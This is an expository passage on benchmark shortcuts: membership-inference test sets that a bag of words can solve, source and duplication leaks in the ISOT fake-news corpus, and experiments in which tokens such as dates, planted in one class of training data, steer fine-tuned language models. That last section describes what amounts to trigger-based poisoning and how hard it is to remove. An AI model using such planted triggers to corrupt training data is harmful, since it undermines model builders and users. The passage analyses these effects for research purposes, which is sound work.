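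Suppose the sample has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, and the limit on false positives is 1%, or ten non-members. One phrase occurs in 30 members and 2 non-members, a second in 12 and 1, and a third in 40 and 10, and no text contains more than one of them. The rule takes the first phrase (ratio 15) and the second (ratio 12). Adding the third would bring the false positives to 13, so the rule stops at two phrases, which identify 4.2% of members at a false positive rate of 0.3%. The rule misses most members, but 42 of the 45 texts it flags are members.

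A phrase that occurs in one member and no non-member has an infinite ratio, so this rule too easily picks words that separate the two groups by chance, and only its score on held-out texts is a valid measure of how well it works.

The rule works even on test sets whose makers tried hard to match the two groups. One such set compares arXiv papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023. At a false positive rate of 1%, the rule identified 2.7% of the February papers using words such as "pre-registered" and "speaker-dependent", while the best attack identified 2.5%. That difference is too small to mean much, and both figures are close to guessing. The clues for March are much stronger. March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", the name of a model released on March 14, or "iccvfinalcopy", a trace of a conference deadline on March 8.

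LAION-MI, a set of captioned images, has a different flaw. Its makers machine-translated the non-members' captions into English, then chose a subset in which members and non-members were hard to tell apart on average. But the translation program never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space, which occurs in 0.3% of members and in no non-members. The greedy rule, using sequences of up to five characters, identified 8.9% of members at a false positive rate of 1%, while the best attack identified 2.5%.

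Das and colleagues beat the best reported result on all eight test sets, though on three by less than a percentage point.

### Keeping authors apart

BookMIA consists of book excerpts. The members come from books that GPT-3 had memorised, and the non-members come from books first published in 2023 or later. A bag-of-words classifier reached an AUC of 91.4% on held-out excerpts, compared with 88.0% for the best membership inference attack.

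If excerpts from one novel are in both the training and test sets, the classifier can learn the hero's name in training and recognise it in the test excerpts. That would show only that the excerpts came from the same book. Das and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with no author in both sets, and AUC fell to 80.3%. About a quarter of the classifier's advantage over guessing, which would give 50%, depended on recurring authors or books. The rest must come from differences that hold across authors.

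Min-K%, the attack that scored 88.0%, does no training on BookMIA, so it cannot benefit from recurring names. It is therefore fairer to compare it with the bag-of-words score from this check, 80.3%, which is lower than the attack's. BookMIA is still a badly flawed test, but on this evidence a bag of words does not clearly beat the best attack on it.

### Which words give the date away

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a review that appeared in the same week, reached the same conclusion with a different classifier. They used a random forest of 500 decision trees, each of which asks at most two questions about a text, such as how often "2023" occurs. Only words found in at least 5% of the training documents could serve as features, and each final group of a tree had to contain at least ten documents. These limits exclude the rare words that cause most chance associations. The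 forest trained on 80% of the documents, and the results are averages over five runs:

| Test set | AUC | Some of the most predictive words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (128-token excerpts) | 0.994 | 2014, 2023, 2022, was |
| BookMIA | 0.937 | didn, wasn, upon, hadn |
| Project Gutenberg, complete books | 0.997 | gutenberg, ebook, online, http |
| Project Gutenberg, trimmed books | 0.889 | colored, mediæval |
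| arXiv papers | 0.690 | mathcal, 2007, 2010, prove |
| arXiv abstracts (ArXivMIA) | 0.596 | training, mathbb, github |
| Stack Exchange posts (StackMIAsub) | 0.612 | magnetic, people, surface |

"Didn" comes from "didn't", and Meeus and colleagues attribute its predictive value to a change of style between "didn't" and "did not". In the arXiv papers, the years come from citations. Abstracts rarely contain dates, so the classifier relies on changes of topic, such as the growing use of "training" and "github", and performs much worse.

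The books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, show how hard it is to repair such a set. The library added the members before February 2019 and the non-members later, but the makers of the test set restricted both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910. The classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because the library had changed the standard text that it adds to its books. For example, Das and colleagues found that it had replaced links ending in ".htm" with links ending in ".html".

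Meeus and colleagues then cut the first and last tenth of every book, which removes most of this added text, and AUC fell only to 0.889. The remaining clues were in the books themselves. Books added to the library later had fewer old spellings such as "mediæval" and fewer racist terms, perhaps because the volunteers had moved on to different kinds of books. Matching the books by publication date had not controlled for when they were digitised.

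Choosing texts from just before and just after the end of training works better. When Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from February and March 2023, their classifier's AUC was 0.534, down from 0.690 for the wider range of dates. This method requires a source that publishes many texts every month and a known training end date.

### A random split, and how to spoil it

If the classifier is really detecting differences in the collections, it should fail when there are none. Meeus and colleagues checked this with the Pile, a large public training collection whose makers set aside a random test portion before anyone trained a model on it. They took 1,000 texts from each portion. They also tried MIMIR, a version of the same data from which other researchers had removed non-members that overlapped with the training data:

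| Part of the Pile | Random split | Light removal | Aggressive removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.497 | 0.516 | 0.580 |
| Web pages | 0.551 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 0.481 | 0.508 | 0.783 |
| arXiv | 0.502 | 0.501 | 0.730 |
| Mathematics exercises | 0.503 | 0.499 | 0.799 |
| Hacker News | 0.488 | 0.497 | – |
| GitHub (program code) | 0.507 | 0.679 | 0.860 |

With the random split, AUC is close to 0.5 everywhere. The classifier therefore does not find differences where none exist, so its results on the other test sets need another explanation.

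Overlapping texts need to be removed because a text labeled as a non-member can still share much of its wording with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-out Wikipedia articles also occur in the training data, and for some GitHub data the figure reaches 76.9%. The light version of MIMIR drops a non-member if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences occur in the training data. The aggressive version drops it if more than 20% of its seven-word sequences do.

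This filter causes a problem because it applies only to the non-members. Suppose half of all short program files begin with the same standard licence. A random split puts the licence in about half the members and half the non-members. The filter then discards nearly all the non-members that contain it and keeps all the members, so "warranty" and other words from the licence become evidence of membership. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *CheckMIABench* that removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it would avoid this. That is no longer possible once the model has trained on the data.

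Their alternative uses models whose makers have published the order of the training texts and copies of the model saved during training. Because the order is random, texts used before a given copy was saved can serve as members and texts used after it as non-members. On a set built this way from the Pile, a bag-of-words classifier had an AUC of 0.505. Six published attacks on models of five sizes scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than guessing.

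### Did the attacks use the years?

*CheckMIABench* illustrates what a blind baseline proves with a simple example. If every member began with the phrase "The quick, brown fox jumps", a program could find the members by looking for the phrase, even if the model had retained nothing from its training. A high score on such a test is therefore no evidence of memorisation, but it also does not show that a particular attack looked for the phrase. Similarly, if a classifier can label sentence pairs without the premise, it does not follow that a classifier given the premise ignores it.

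The attacks could plausibly use dates without being designed to. Min-K% takes the tokens (words or parts of words) that the model finds least probable, typically the lowest 20%, and averages their log probabilities. A low average suggests that the text is new to the model. In a 32-token excerpt, the lowest 20% is six tokens. Suppose a model that finished training in 2022 gives "2023" a log probability of −9 but would give an earlier year −3, and the year is among the six tokens in either case. The later year lowers the average by (9 − 3)/6 = 1. The date makes the text look like a non-member, whether or not the model trained on that page.

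The attacks' results on cleaner data fit this explanation. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a refinement called Min-K%++ has an AUC of 0.70 on WikiMIA against Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile. Meeus and colleagues measured 0.51 for the same attack on randomly split Wikipedia articles, against a closely related model. Overlap between members and non-members also makes the random-split test harder, so dates may not account for the whole difference.

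Das and colleagues describe an experiment that gives more direct evidence. Other researchers compared arXiv papers from the Pile with papers from successively later periods, and the attacks scored higher as the gap in time widened. The models had trained on none of the later papers, so a wider gap could not have improved their memory of the members. The scores must have risen because the texts differed more, though this does not show which words mattered.

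Zhang and colleagues propose an attack that trains a classifier on the updates a text would cause inside the model. When trained on part of WikiMIA, the classifier reached an AUC of up to 0.96 on the rest, but when trained on a set of arXiv papers, it reached only 0.66 on WikiMIA. An attack that uses the model's internal state can still learn the peculiarities of a test set, so word-count baselines are equally useful for probes of internal states.

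### Newer test sets

Later benchmarks have often repeated the mistake. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025), in *FiMMIA*, extended the blind tests to recent sets of texts and images. For images, their classifiers used simple features such as colour and texture. The figures are AUCs in percent:

| Test set | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 (text) | 99.8 | 99.9 |
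| WikiMIA-hard (text) | 64.0 | 57.7 |
| VL-MIA (32-token texts) | 96.2 | 84.9 |
| VL-MIA (Flickr photographs) | 94.2 | 99.1 |
| VL-MIA (DALL-E images) | 84.0 | 99.9 |

WikiMIA-24 moves the non-members to 2024 and later, so it has the same flaw as the original. On WikiMIA-hard, however, the baseline scores about six points lower than the attack in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), which has the model continue the opening of a text several times and measures how closely the continuations match the real ending. The gap could reflect memorization, although a stronger blind classifier might narrow it.

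Emelyanov and colleagues describe LAION-MI as mostly unaffected because they identified only 1.1% of members from image features at a false positive rate of 1%. This is consistent with the earlier finding of 8.9%, which came from the captions, since a test set can be flawed in only one part of the input.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt so far at a clean set. It uses OLMo 2, a language model whose makers have published all its training data. Shi and colleagues matched members to non-members on vocabulary in all nine kinds of text, and on date and quality where they could. A bag-of-words classifier then scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on each kind. The best attack had an average AUC of 0.68, and the average across attacks was 0.58.

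Despite those averages, the better attacks succeeded on two sets of school mathematics problems, averaging 0.88 and 0.90, although word counts could not separate the groups. They averaged between 0.50 and 0.64 on ordinary web text, scientific papers, code and conversations. *CheckMIABench* also mentions recent work in which attacks that need much more computation, because they require training many comparison models, succeeded on pretraining data. The failure of the less computationally demanding attacks on clean data therefore doesn't show that language models keep no detectable trace of their training texts.

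Shi and colleagues then replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones to see how a mismatch affects the scores. Some scores rose and others fell. On mathematical web pages, one attack's AUC rose by 0.42 and another's fell by 0.31. An attack that treats predictable text as a sign of membership will score too high if the members are simpler than the non-members, and too low if they are harder. A flawed test set can therefore lead to the wrong ranking of attacks, as well as inflate all their scores.

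Researchers still use WikiMIA to rank new attacks. *Gap-K%* (2026) uses it alongside MIMIR, and *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports its main results on WikiMIA and StackMIAsub, where its method beats the strongest rival by 1.7% on WikiMIA's original texts. When a bag of words comes close to a perfect score, a lead of that size could as easily reflect better detection of dates as of membership. Some papers add a version of WikiMIA in which ChatGPT has paraphrased the training texts, according to *PDR* (2026). This tests whether an attack depends on exact wording, but a faithful paraphrase of a page about a 2014 event will still include the year.

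Meeus and colleagues recommend that every new attack come with a baseline that has no access to the model. Requiring the attack to beat this baseline works only if a noticeably higher score is possible. On WikiMIA the baseline is nearly perfect, so even an attack that detected membership perfectly would score only slightly higher.

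## Fake news: the word Reuters

A publisher's name can predict the label as reliably as a year can. The ISOT corpus contains 21,417 real news articles, all from the Reuters news agency, and 23,481 fake ones from websites that Wikipedia or the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had flagged as unreliable. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Labelling every article without the tag as fake, and the rest as real, would produce about 180 errors in the whole corpus and an F1 of about 0.996 with fake articles as the positive class.

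The corpus is popular, and *Trust Oriented Explainable AI for Fake News Detection* (2026) still uses it. *Transforming Fake News* (2021) gives the original benchmark as 92% accuracy for a linear classifier on single words, and later systems have passed 99%. Verma audited the corpus to find out what these scores measure. Deleting "Reuters" makes very little difference, although the word looks like an extreme case of a single-word shortcut.

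### Three leaks

Verma looked for three ways the corpus reveals the label. The first is the topic attached to each article. Real articles have the topics "politicsNews" and "worldnews", and fake ones have six others, such as "left-news" and "Middle-east". No topic occurs in both classes, so a classifier that sees only the topic makes no mistakes. An earlier paper, *FakeSwarm* (2023), reported that articles opening with "Reuters" were always real and removed the source, but described the topics as unhelpful for telling the classes apart. Twitter16, one of the tweet collections in which time reveals the label, has a similar flaw. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021) matched the best published results on it using only the first three digits of each tweet's ID, which depend on the date.

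The second leak is the source tag, and the third is duplication. There are 6,251 duplicate articles, nearly all of them fake, and in an ordinary random split 19.4% of the test articles also occur word for word in the training set. Verma measured the effect of each leak with the same logistic regression on TF-IDF values:

| Input | F1 |
|---|---|
| Topic label only | 1.0000 |
| Title and body, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
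| Title and body, source tag removed | 0.9886 |
| Title and body, duplicates removed | 0.9865 |
| Title and body, tag and duplicates removed | 0.9814 |

The second row already leaves out the topic label, so the fall from 0.9935 to 0.9814 is due only to removing the tag and the duplicates. The gap to a perfect score nearly triples, from 0.0065 to 0.0186, so the leaks matter when comparing systems that score close to 1. But 0.9814 is still far too high for a program that cannot check whether anything in an article is true. Verma also tested the procedure by shuffling the labels, and AUC dropped to 0.497.

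### Deleting a thousand words

Perhaps other words had simply taken over from "Reuters". Verma deleted the most heavily weighted single words, along with every word pair containing them, and measured F1 again:

| Words deleted | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.966 | 0.960 | 0.938 | 0.926 |

F1 declines slowly, so the signal is spread over many words, and a classifier without the top 1,000 still does well.

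The first words removed included "said", "video", "image", "featured", "getty" and four weekday names. Reuters reports attribute statements with "said" and give the weekday of events. The articles from the flagged websites contain leftover web-publishing text, such as "featured image" and Getty photo credits. Verma concludes that the classifier has learned a house style. That is probably most of what it learned, but "obama", "hillary", "republican" and "minister" were also among the first 20 words removed, and these relate more to subject matter. Nearly half of the real articles are world news, which often mentions ministers.

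A simple calculation shows why a cue of this kind still works after many of its words are deleted. The average training article has non-zero values for 190 words and word pairs. Suppose each points to the correct class 60% of the time, independently of the others, and the classifier takes a majority vote. It will then be right 99.7% of the time. Deleting half of the words and pairs lowers its accuracy to 97.7%. Real words are far from independent, so these figures are only illustrative.

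Other feature choices also made little difference. Verma tried nine versions, with vocabularies from 5,000 to 175,406 terms, and F1 stayed between 0.977 and 0.984. The smallest vocabulary did best. Even a classifier that used only the titles scored 0.927.

Some other news collections come closer to the single-word pattern. In *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?*, Iceland (2023) trained AdaBoost, a model that combines many one-word rules, on the titles in several datasets. On a collection from the data-sharing site Kaggle, the first rule used the word "york" and was right for 80% of the training titles, presumably because many of them name the *New York Times*. On ISOT titles, the first rule used "video" and was right for 66%. In *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) studied FakeNewsNet, which takes its labels from fact-checking sites.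 They found that the words most indicative of unreliable news were mostly celebrity names, including "brad", "pitt" and "jenner", and attribute this to the kind of story the fact-checkers chose to examine.

### A few hundred articles are enough

Verma also trained the classifier on smaller samples, with the leaks removed:

| Training articles | 135 | 271 | 543 | 1,358 | 2,717 | 6,794 | 27,177 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
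| F1 | 0.680 | 0.870 | 0.933 | 0.937 | 0.958 | 0.971 | 0.981 |

The score with 135 articles is worse than it looks, because 46.1% of the test articles are fake and a program that calls everything fake would have an F1 of 0.631. As with any small sample, the classifier has trouble telling chance differences in word use from real differences between the classes. Quadrupling the sample to 543 articles largely solves this problem, and a further fifty-fold increase raises the score by less than five points.

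The extra articles mainly improve the classifier's estimates of how Reuters and the flagged websites write, so the curve is less encouraging than it would be in most projects. Verma takes the quick rise as a sign that the task requires little inference. It isn't proof, since a legitimate task can also be easy. A few hundred articles might be enough to tell sport from finance, for example. The quick rise is suspicious here because the task is supposed to be detecting fake news, which should be harder.

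### New topics and fewer fakes

To test whether the learned style carries over to other topics, Verma divided the corpus by topic, training the classifiers on Reuters political news and three of the fake topics and testing them on Reuters world news and the other three fake topics. The main results come from the classifier that did best on the validation data, the part of the corpus reserved for choosing between models. It was a passive-aggressive classifier, a linear model that changes its weights only when a training article falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it.

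Its F1 fell from 0.991 on the random split to 0.807. But only 11.9% of the articles in the new test set are fake, compared with 46.1% before, and F1 depends on this proportion. The published figures are enough to separate the two changes. The classifier found 95.0% of the fake articles in the new test set, down from 98.8%. It also wrongly flagged 5.5% of the real ones, up from 0.6%. Applying each pair of error rates to each class proportion gives these values of F1:

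| | 46.1% fake | 11.9% fake |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates on the random split | 0.991 | 0.973 |
| Error rates on the topic split | 0.943 | 0.807 |

Verma obtained almost exactly the table's lower left value, 0.9427, by repeatedly discarding real articles from the test set until the proportions matched, and concludes that class proportions and a badly placed decision boundary explain most of the fall. How much of the fall is attributed to proportions depends on which change is made first. If the proportions change first and the error rates stay the same, the score falls by less than two points. About 12 of the 18 points appear only when both change, because a higher rate of false alarms lowers the score much more when nearly nine articles in ten are real.

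The classifier's errors on the topic split come partly from where its decision boundary lies. The best possible boundary would have given an F1 of 0.889, but finding it requires labelled articles from the new topics.

Verma measures the loss of ranking quality with average precision, which is the precision averaged over each point where a fake article appears in a ranking from most to least suspicious. It fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475. Verma treats this measure as unaffected by class proportions, which is not quite right, since a random ranking has an average precision equal to the share of fake articles. A better baseline is the test by date described below, in which 11.3% of the articles were fake and average precision was 0.9964. The loss from that baseline is still 4.9 points, so class proportions explain little of it. AUC, which does not depend on class proportions, fell from 0.9995 to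 0.9872, meaning that the classifier ranked a real article as more suspicious than a fake one in 1.3% of pairs instead of 0.05%.

This is still a very good ranking, partly because the test is easy. All the real articles in the new topics also come from Reuters, so the split doesn't test whether the classifier can recognise real news from other sources.

### Newer articles and a larger model

To test by date, Verma trained on the oldest 70% of the articles and tested on the newest 20%. After correction for class proportions, F1 was 0.991, the same as on the random split. Splitting by date, which people often recommend as more realistic, did not expose the shortcut, presumably because Reuters and the websites kept writing as they had before.

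Verma then repeated the tests with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT with about 66 million adjustable weights, on the same articles and splits:

| Split | Linear model, F1 | Linear model, average precision | DistilBERT, F1 | DistilBERT, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9905 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 1.0000 |
| Date | 0.9774 | 0.9964 | 0.9922 | 0.9999 |
| Topic | 0.8067 | 0.9475 | 0.2592 | 0.8711 |

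DistilBERT does better than the linear model on the first two splits and much worse on the third, where it labelled about 77% of the genuine world news as fake. Some of this is again due to the decision boundary, since the best possible one would have raised its F1 to 0.802. But its ranking also worsened more, losing 12.9 points of average precision compared with 5.2 for the linear model. Verma trained DistilBERT with five random seeds, and all five runs had lower average precision on the topic split than the linear model.

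The problem did not show up in validation because the validation data came from the same topics as the training data. DistilBERT's F1 on them was 0.9995, so anyone choosing between the two models by validation score would have picked the one that failed.

Verma's explanation is that the corpus contains no true and false articles from the same publisher, so nothing in the training data favours a rule about truth over a rule about style. A stronger model then learns the easier rule more precisely. Verma tested only one stronger model, DistilBERT, and did not search for better training settings. DistilBERT's input also included punctuation and digits, while the linear model's did not. Verma argues that this could only have helped DistilBERT, but punctuation is also part of a publisher's house style, and the extra detail may have made the shortcut easier to learn.

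Iceland also found that neural language models did best on the collection they had trained on and mostly performed close to chance on others. AdaBoost seemed to transfer better, but the 50 rules it learned from ISOT titles use words that appear in only 20% of FakeNewsNet titles, so it must have given most of the remaining titles the same answer. Because three quarters of the news in FakeNewsNet is true, a program that always answered "true" would have an F1 of about 0.86, with true news as the positive class.

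### What the LIAR test can show

In the last test, Verma trained the three models on all of the de-duplicated ISOT articles and then had them classify 1,267 statements from LIAR, a collection of short political claims that PolitiFact had checked. AUC was 0.54 for logistic regression, 0.56 for the passive-aggressive classifier and 0.57 for DistilBERT. All three were less accurate than answering "real" every time, which is right for 56% of the statements.

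Verma calls this the decisive test, but it changes several things at once, including text length. The statements average 18 words, while the ISOT articles average 415. A diffuse cue needs a long text because it adds up many weak hints. In the voting example, the classifier would be right about a statement with nine usable words only 73% of the time, even if every word were as informative as before. Verma checked that each statement contains at least one word from the ISOT vocabulary, which is a weak requirement. But ISOT titles are short too, and the classifier trained on titles alone reached an F1 of 0.927. Shortness can therefore explain part of the drop, but probably not a drop to nearly the level of guessing.

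LIAR is also hard for models that train on it. Iceland cites accuracies of 60% to 62% for the same true/false split. When Iceland dropped the two middle categories of truthfulness, which should make the task easier, 12 models scored between 51% and 70%. A fair baseline for the ISOT models is therefore a score in the low sixties, and the passive-aggressive classifier's 52% is modestly below that. The labels also differ in kind, because PolitiFact judged each LIAR statement on its merits, while an ISOT article is labeled fake because of the website it came from.

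The test shows that high scores on ISOT are no evidence that a model can check claims, but it cannot show how the same models would do on full articles from other publishers. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) tried something closer to that, training a multilingual neural model on ISOT and testing it on WELFake, another collection of full-length articles. Accuracy was 50.1%. However, the paper's results are inconsistent. For a model trained on WELFake and tested on ISOT, it reports an accuracy of 50% and an F1, averaged over the two classes, of 0.006. An F1 that low would mean that nearly every answer was wrong, which looks more like swapped labels than a failure to generalise.

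### Publishers the classifier has never seen

Collections with many publishers provide better evidence because researchers can keep some publishers out of training. *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification* (Bozarth and Budak, 2020) tested five published classifiers this way. One feeds TF-IDF values for words and word pairs into a small neural network. On 304,000 articles from 130 news sites, its AUC was 0.97 with a random split and 0.72 when the test articles came from sites it had not trained on.

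Bozarth and Budak had already deleted 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites, so the publishers' names cannot explain the gap. They suggest that other writing habits identified the sites, such as the *New York Times* calling the president "Mr." A sixth classifier of this kind could be built around a thousand such habits, which no list of site names would cover.

On articles about the 2016 US election, all five classifiers wrongly flagged credible conservative-leaning sites more often than credible liberal-leaning ones, and four of them wrongly flagged small credible sites more often than large ones. One possible reason for the political difference is that the training data had few liberal-leaning fake news sites.

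Zhou and colleagues found a similar drop on the same collection, using equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles:

| | Random split | Unseen sites | Random split, arbitrary site labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, titles | 77.5% | 67.2% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, titles and articles | 96.9% | 80.4% | 95.0% |

For the last column, they assigned the labels "reliable" and "unreliable" to whole sites at random. These labels are unrelated to reliability, so a model can beat 50% on new articles only by recognising which site they came from. RoBERTa lost just two points. A model that only identifies sites would therefore be expected to score about 97% with the true labels, though this does not prove that RoBERTa does nothing else.

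The model's 80.4% accuracy on unseen sites suggests that some of what it learned applies to new sites. But accuracy varied from below 60% to over 90% depending on which sites were held out, and the model did best on sites that resembled training sites with the same label. As in Verma's test, accuracy showed no clear decline on new articles from later dates, whereas two of Bozarth and Budak's text classifiers did get worse on later articles.

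### The same style, true and false

Even testing a classifier on unseen sites does not show whether it can tell true articles from false ones if every article inherits its site's label. Zhou and colleagues cite a *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen. The report was accurate, and reliable outlets ran much the same story, but the dataset labels it unreliable.

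Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, separated style from truth by having a language model add a sentence to news articles and then checking by hand whether each sentence was true. The true and false sentences therefore had the same author. A neural detector that could spot machine-written additions to human articles with about 95% accuracy told the true sentences from the false ones only 71% of the time. Part of that accuracy was an artefact of length, since the false additions tended to be longer and length alone gave 56%. On short false answers, the detector's accuracy was 62%.

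In a second experiment, they reversed the meaning of statements in *New York Times* articles by adding and removing "not" and "no", keeping the total number of negations the same. The detector was right 53% of the time with two changes per article and 65% with ten. A bag-of-words classifier would have even less information to use, since an edited article contains almost exactly the same words as the original.

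One volunteer who judged the added sentences from the text alone scored an F1 of 0.68, close to the detector's 0.71. Another, who was allowed to look things up, scored 0.84.

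## Language models: inserted tokens and activation probes

A word-count classifier's only information about a word is where it occurred in the training sample. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of other text, in which "Spielberg" is used as a name and "boring" as a complaint. That could help it ignore words that have nothing to do with the label. DistilBERT did worse than word counts on new topics in the fake-news audit, which is a reason for doubt, but that corpus mixed many cues of unknown strength.

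### A date in every review

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted a token such as a date into training texts of one class and then fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further on the new task). In an example on the paper's project page, "2014-09-25" appears before a company's statement about cutting costs.

The fine-tuning method was LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices whose width is called the rank. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-1 correction has 8,192 trainable parameters and a rank-64 correction has about 524,000, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

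The main experiments used ranks of 1, 16, 32 and 64 on five models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters. The four datasets were IMDb film reviews, financial texts, multiple-choice questions from CommonSenseQA, and short biographies labelled by occupation. Mateos Salles and colleagues inserted tokens into none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the training texts in the chosen class. They added either one token per text or enough tokens to equal 5% or 10% of the text's length. They tried dates, country names and HTML tags.

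In the most extreme test, every training text of one class contained one date, and the rank was 64. The researchers then put a date into all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class:

| Dates in training | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| In class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| In class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

The number of test texts matches that of IMDb, whose test reviews are half positive and half negative. If these are the IMDb reviews, the model in the second row mislabelled at least 12,186 of the 12,500 reviews in class 1, or 97%. A rule that looked only for an inserted date made no errors on the training data, so using the wording of the reviews could not have improved training accuracy.

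*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a thesis that extends the work, reports that the inserted tokens still affected accuracy when they were all different dates. The model had apparently learned to respond to dates in general. In a bag of words that treats each date as a separate word, each would have appeared only once, and a minimum document frequency would have removed them all. In this case, what the language model had already learned about dates made the shortcut easier to learn.

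### What the accuracy gaps measure

Few real datasets mark every text of a class, and many of the experiments marked only half. Mateos Salles and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies on the separate classes. They compared it on test data marked in the same way as the training data and on test data without the tokens. These are the differences, in percentage points, for a model with 335 million parameters on IMDb:

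| Inserted into half of one class | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One date | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| One country name | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| One HTML tag | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
| Dates, 10% of length | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |
| Country names, 10% of length | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tags, 10% of length | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |

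Mateos Salles and colleagues conclude that a higher rank makes a model rely more on a light cue and less on a heavy one. Single dates don't fit this pattern, and the thesis calls them an outlier.

The gaps could not have been much larger, even with the near-total switch in predictions, because only half of the reviews in one of the two classes contain tokens. The gap is therefore a quarter of the difference that the tokens make to accuracy on those reviews. A model that labels 84% of them correctly without tokens and all of them with tokens has a gap of 4 points. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a gap of less than one point on IMDb. A gap of about this size would result if the tokens fully determined the model's predictions on those reviews and it already labeled 96% of them correctly without tokens.

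CommonSenseQA has five classes, so the largest possible gap is about 10 points. With heavy marking, the smallest model had a gap of 9.5 to 10.0 at every rank, meaning it got nearly all the marked questions right with the tokens and hardly any without them.

This is also a reason to doubt that a higher rank protects a model from a heavy cue. When the researchers trained the smallest model for 30,000 steps instead of 500, its gap on IMDb fell from 20.1 to 5.3 points at rank 1 and from 7.0 to 4.3 at rank 64. A rank-1 correction probably just learns film sentiment more slowly, which leaves more mistakes that the tokens can correct. A small gap at rank 64 does not mean that a misleading token would have little effect, since one date switched nearly all the predictions at that rank.

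Mateos Salles explains this differently. An inserted token shifts the model's representation of every text in roughly the same direction, so a rank of 1 is enough to use it, while learning the real task takes several directions. With heavy marking, the extra rank goes to the real task. With light marking, the token alone supposedly reduces the training error to almost its minimum, so the extra rank only sharpens the shortcut. The claim about training error is hard to accept when only half of a class is marked, because a rule based on the token alone would be right for just 75% of the reviews. The thesis presents the account as a set of assumptions that fit the results, and says it is not a proof.

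A missing token can also cause errors. If half of the reviews in class 1 contain a token and none in class 0 do, a review without one has only a one-in-three chance of belonging to class 1. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters had a gap of 12.3 points on IMDb under heavy marking, so its accuracy on the affected reviews was about 49 points lower when they had no tokens. LoRA is not the cause of the problem, since the gaps still ranged from 1.5 to 14.8 points when Mateos Salles updated all the weights of five models.

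### A cue that is never wrong

The experiments varied how many texts contained the inserted token but not how reliably it indicated the class, because the researchers never inserted it into training texts of another class. Natural cues usually have exceptions. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the rest of a review favours class 0 by 20 to 1. A word that goes with class 1 65% of the time, as "not" did with the correct warrant in the argument dataset, multiplies the odds of class 1 by 65/35, or about 1.9, so class 0 remains far more likely. If the word goes with class 1 99.9% of the time, it multiplies those odds by 999 and makes class 1 more likely.

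Following a cue with no known exceptions may therefore be a sensible use of the training data. The experiment shows that prior training does not prevent a model from doing this, but it provides little evidence about how closely a model follows a cue that is right 65% of the time. In Gardner and colleagues' test of single words from SNLI, which is closer to the natural case, the words changed the average probability of a label by 8 to 15 points.

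To show how unusual their token is, Mateos Salles and colleagues use conditional entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label remains once a word is known to be present. With two classes, and p as the share of the word's texts that belong to one of them, it is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy H is 1 for a word split evenly between the classes, 0.93 for one split 65 to 35, and 0 for a word found in only one class. Most tokens in IMDb and CommonSenseQA have high entropy, so they predict little by themselves. But this check excluded tokens found in fewer than 50 texts, and most one-class words are rarer than that. Some common cues are also almost never wrong, such as "(Reuters)" in the ISOT corpus. The planted date is a good model for cues like "(Reuters)" but a poor one for "Spielberg".

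Such a cue is hard for the people training a model to notice. Mateos Salles and colleagues found that the training error fell normally despite the inserted tokens. They suggest checking whether the model's attention, the weight it gives to each token of a text, is more concentrated in one class than in the other. Their illustration compares a marked review with a much longer unmarked one, but attention spreads out more over a longer text even without a cue. Comparing the same review with and without the token would be a fairer test.

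Paraphrasing the training texts with language models only partly prevents manipulation by inserted tokens. It lowered the success rate from 50.1% to 18.8%. Paraphrasing removed stray markup and punctuation but often kept dates and names, which a faithful paraphrase should preserve. In eight settings where more than 75% of the tokens remained after paraphrasing, manipulation still succeeded 62% to 85% of the time.

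### How a neutral word comes to resemble an opinion

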